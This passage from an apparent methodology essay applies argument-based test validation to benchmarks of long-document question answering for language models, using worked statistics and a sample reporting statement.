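Authors could follow all eight recommendations and still not show that the evidence, taken together, supports their claim. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument. The tester first sets out each step from the test-taker's answers to the final claim or decision, along with the assumptions behind each step, and then checks those assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Kane's image of a bridge with several spans to explain that one failed step can be enough to invalidate the conclusion. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators,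 advise starting with the most doubtful assumptions.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) turns this approach into a checklist of 16 questions for language tests. In Sugawara and Tsugita's view, passing a test is only evidence of understanding, not a definition of it, and how people interpret that evidence depends on what they need the system to do.

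Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions like A, two about each of 200 annual reports. A model receives the whole report with each question and answers 368 (92%) correctly. The benchmark's authors claim that the model understands long reports, and a bank wants to use it to assess loans.

**From answers to a score.** The score of 92% is accurate only if the stored answers are correct, each question has one right answer, and the scoring program accepts "£14m" as well as "£14 million". The authors can have a second person answer the questions and check a sample of the program's decisions. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score is no evidence about unchecked parts of the work. If the program compared only the figures, the score does not show whether the model cited the right pages.

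**From the score to similar questions.** If the 400 questions are independent draws from one source, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.027

Questions about the same report are not fully independent, because one badly scanned report can cause several errors. With two questions per report, this matters little. If all 400 came from only 20 reports, and answers within a report had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about as much as 138 independent questions:

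400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138

The margin would then be about 4.5 points. A benchmark of questions like A can pass this step easily if it includes enough different reports.

The argument fails at the step from similar questions to whole-document understanding, because none of the questions requires combining information from across a report. This gap is a case of construct under-representation. Suppose a second model also scores 92%, but the first would get 80% of questions like B right and the second only 20%. Adding more questions like A to the benchmark wouldn't reveal this difference.

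The most direct fix is to add questions like B and C and score each kind separately. Benchmark authors would have to show that the new questions need several parts of the report. For question B, they could remove page 3 or page 112 and check that the score falls to the level of guessing. For question C, they would need experts to agree on what a good answer includes, and to check how often two graders give the same mark.

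Alternatively, the authors could keep only questions like A and show that scores on them predict scores on questions like B and C. They would need a theory of how the abilities relate, such as a nomological network, and results from many systems, including ones that use retrieval. They would also have to repeat the check as models change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examined how strongly scores on four benchmarks correlate. A single statistical component accounted for 92% of the variation among scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering arrived. One score was therefore a much better proxy for the others among the older models.

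If neither kind of evidence is available, benchmark authors can narrow the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this for the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 models predicted six outcomes in the lives of American 15-year-olds from surveys of more than 4,200 families. The best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a lay-off, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The survey had missed some important facts and was small for its 12,942 variables, so these scores don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data typically available will very likely be poor. Similarly, if a benchmark consists of questions like A, its authors could replace "understands long reports" with "finds stated figures in long annual reports".

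Even a sound claim about an ability doesn't settle whether someone should rely on it for a particular purpose. Cook and Hatala give the example of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for cancer screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often finds cancers that don't need treatment. But the test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

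Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for this step from Kane. The decision rule should reflect the costs and benefits, be fair to different groups, and have no harmful wider effects compared with the alternatives. If the bank uses the model to assess loans, missing a one-off gain could cost it millions. Small firms that publish scanned reports might get wrong assessments more often than large firms. Companies might also learn to put good news in the parts of a report that the model tends to use. The bank can learn almost nothing about these risks from the 92% score.

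If the bank only wants to fill a spreadsheet with figures from reports, it doesn't need to show that the model understands whole documents. About 800 of every 10,000 figures would be wrong, which might be acceptable if a clerk checks each figure against the page the model cites. The bank would first need to test whether those citations are right, since the benchmark scored only the figures.

### Looking up one figure is a real task

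The best defence of local questions is that people often want one figure from a long report without reading the other 119 pages, as in the spreadsheet example. Tito and colleagues' trial supports this because its multi-page questions were unnatural. Kamalloo and colleagues' finding that only a small number of questions needed document-level reasoning supports it more weakly.

Finding a figure also takes skill, because a model has to work out what the user means, locate the right table among many similar ones, and choose the correct row, year and unit. In *VELD-QA*, models often failed on financial tables even when they were given the right page. A test that gives models whole reports and asks the questions analysts ask can therefore have high ecological validity and still be hard. It is also cheaper and more reliable to score than a test of judgement.

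Bowman and Dahl see a problem with using natural questions as a guide to what people need. Such questions usually come from users of a particular product, so they reflect what those users think it can do. Someone who expects a search engine to return a single fact will ask for one. Users of today's AI agents may ask for more, so old search logs probably understate the demand for questions like C. How often people ask a question also doesn't show how much depends on the answer. An analyst may look up fifty figures and ask only once whether the pump maker can halve its debt, even though the loan depends on that answer.

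The defence also doesn't cover every local question. "What is the total in this table?" is realistic if the user is looking at a table and the model receives it too, but not if the model has to infer which table the user means.

The defence succeeds for clear questions that people really ask. A benchmark called "Finding Information in Long Reports" doesn't need any questions like C. But the defence supports only a claim about finding information. Even if every user wanted only single figures, a perfect score would be evidence that a model can find them, but not that it can combine information from across a report. The wider claim might be true, but it would need separate evidence.

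### A reporting statement for a mixed benchmark

A benchmark with several kinds of question can support more than one claim if its authors keep the evidence for each separate. In this invented example, a benchmark has 400 questions on 240 annual reports. Every report has one lookup question like A, 100 of them also have a comparison question like B, and 60 also have a judgement question like C. Model X gets 81% of all the questions right. Its results could be reported like this:

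> Model X received the complete report, 110 pages on average, with each question. The 240 lookup questions each need one passage or table, the 100 comparison questions need two passages at least 20 pages apart, and the 60 judgement questions need evidence from at least five sections. Two analysts graded the judgement answers against an agreed list of points. The lookup questions come from an older benchmark whose writers saw one page at a time, and editors reworded them so that each has one right answer in the full report. The other questions are new. Model X answered 93% of the lookup questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 90% to 96%), 71% of the comparison questions (62% to 80%) and 48% of the judgement questions (36% to 61%). Without the report, it scored 3%, 8% and 5%. Its comparison score fell to 11% when either passage was missing, and its judgement score fell to 20% when it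 received only the most useful section. These results are strong evidence that Model X can find stated figures in annual reports, and good evidence that it can often connect two distant passages. They are limited evidence that it can weigh information from many parts of a report, because there are only 60 judgement questions and it failed about half of them. The benchmark did not test contracts, scientific papers or books. The overall score of 81% should not be quoted as a score for whole-document understanding, because 60% of the questions are lookups.
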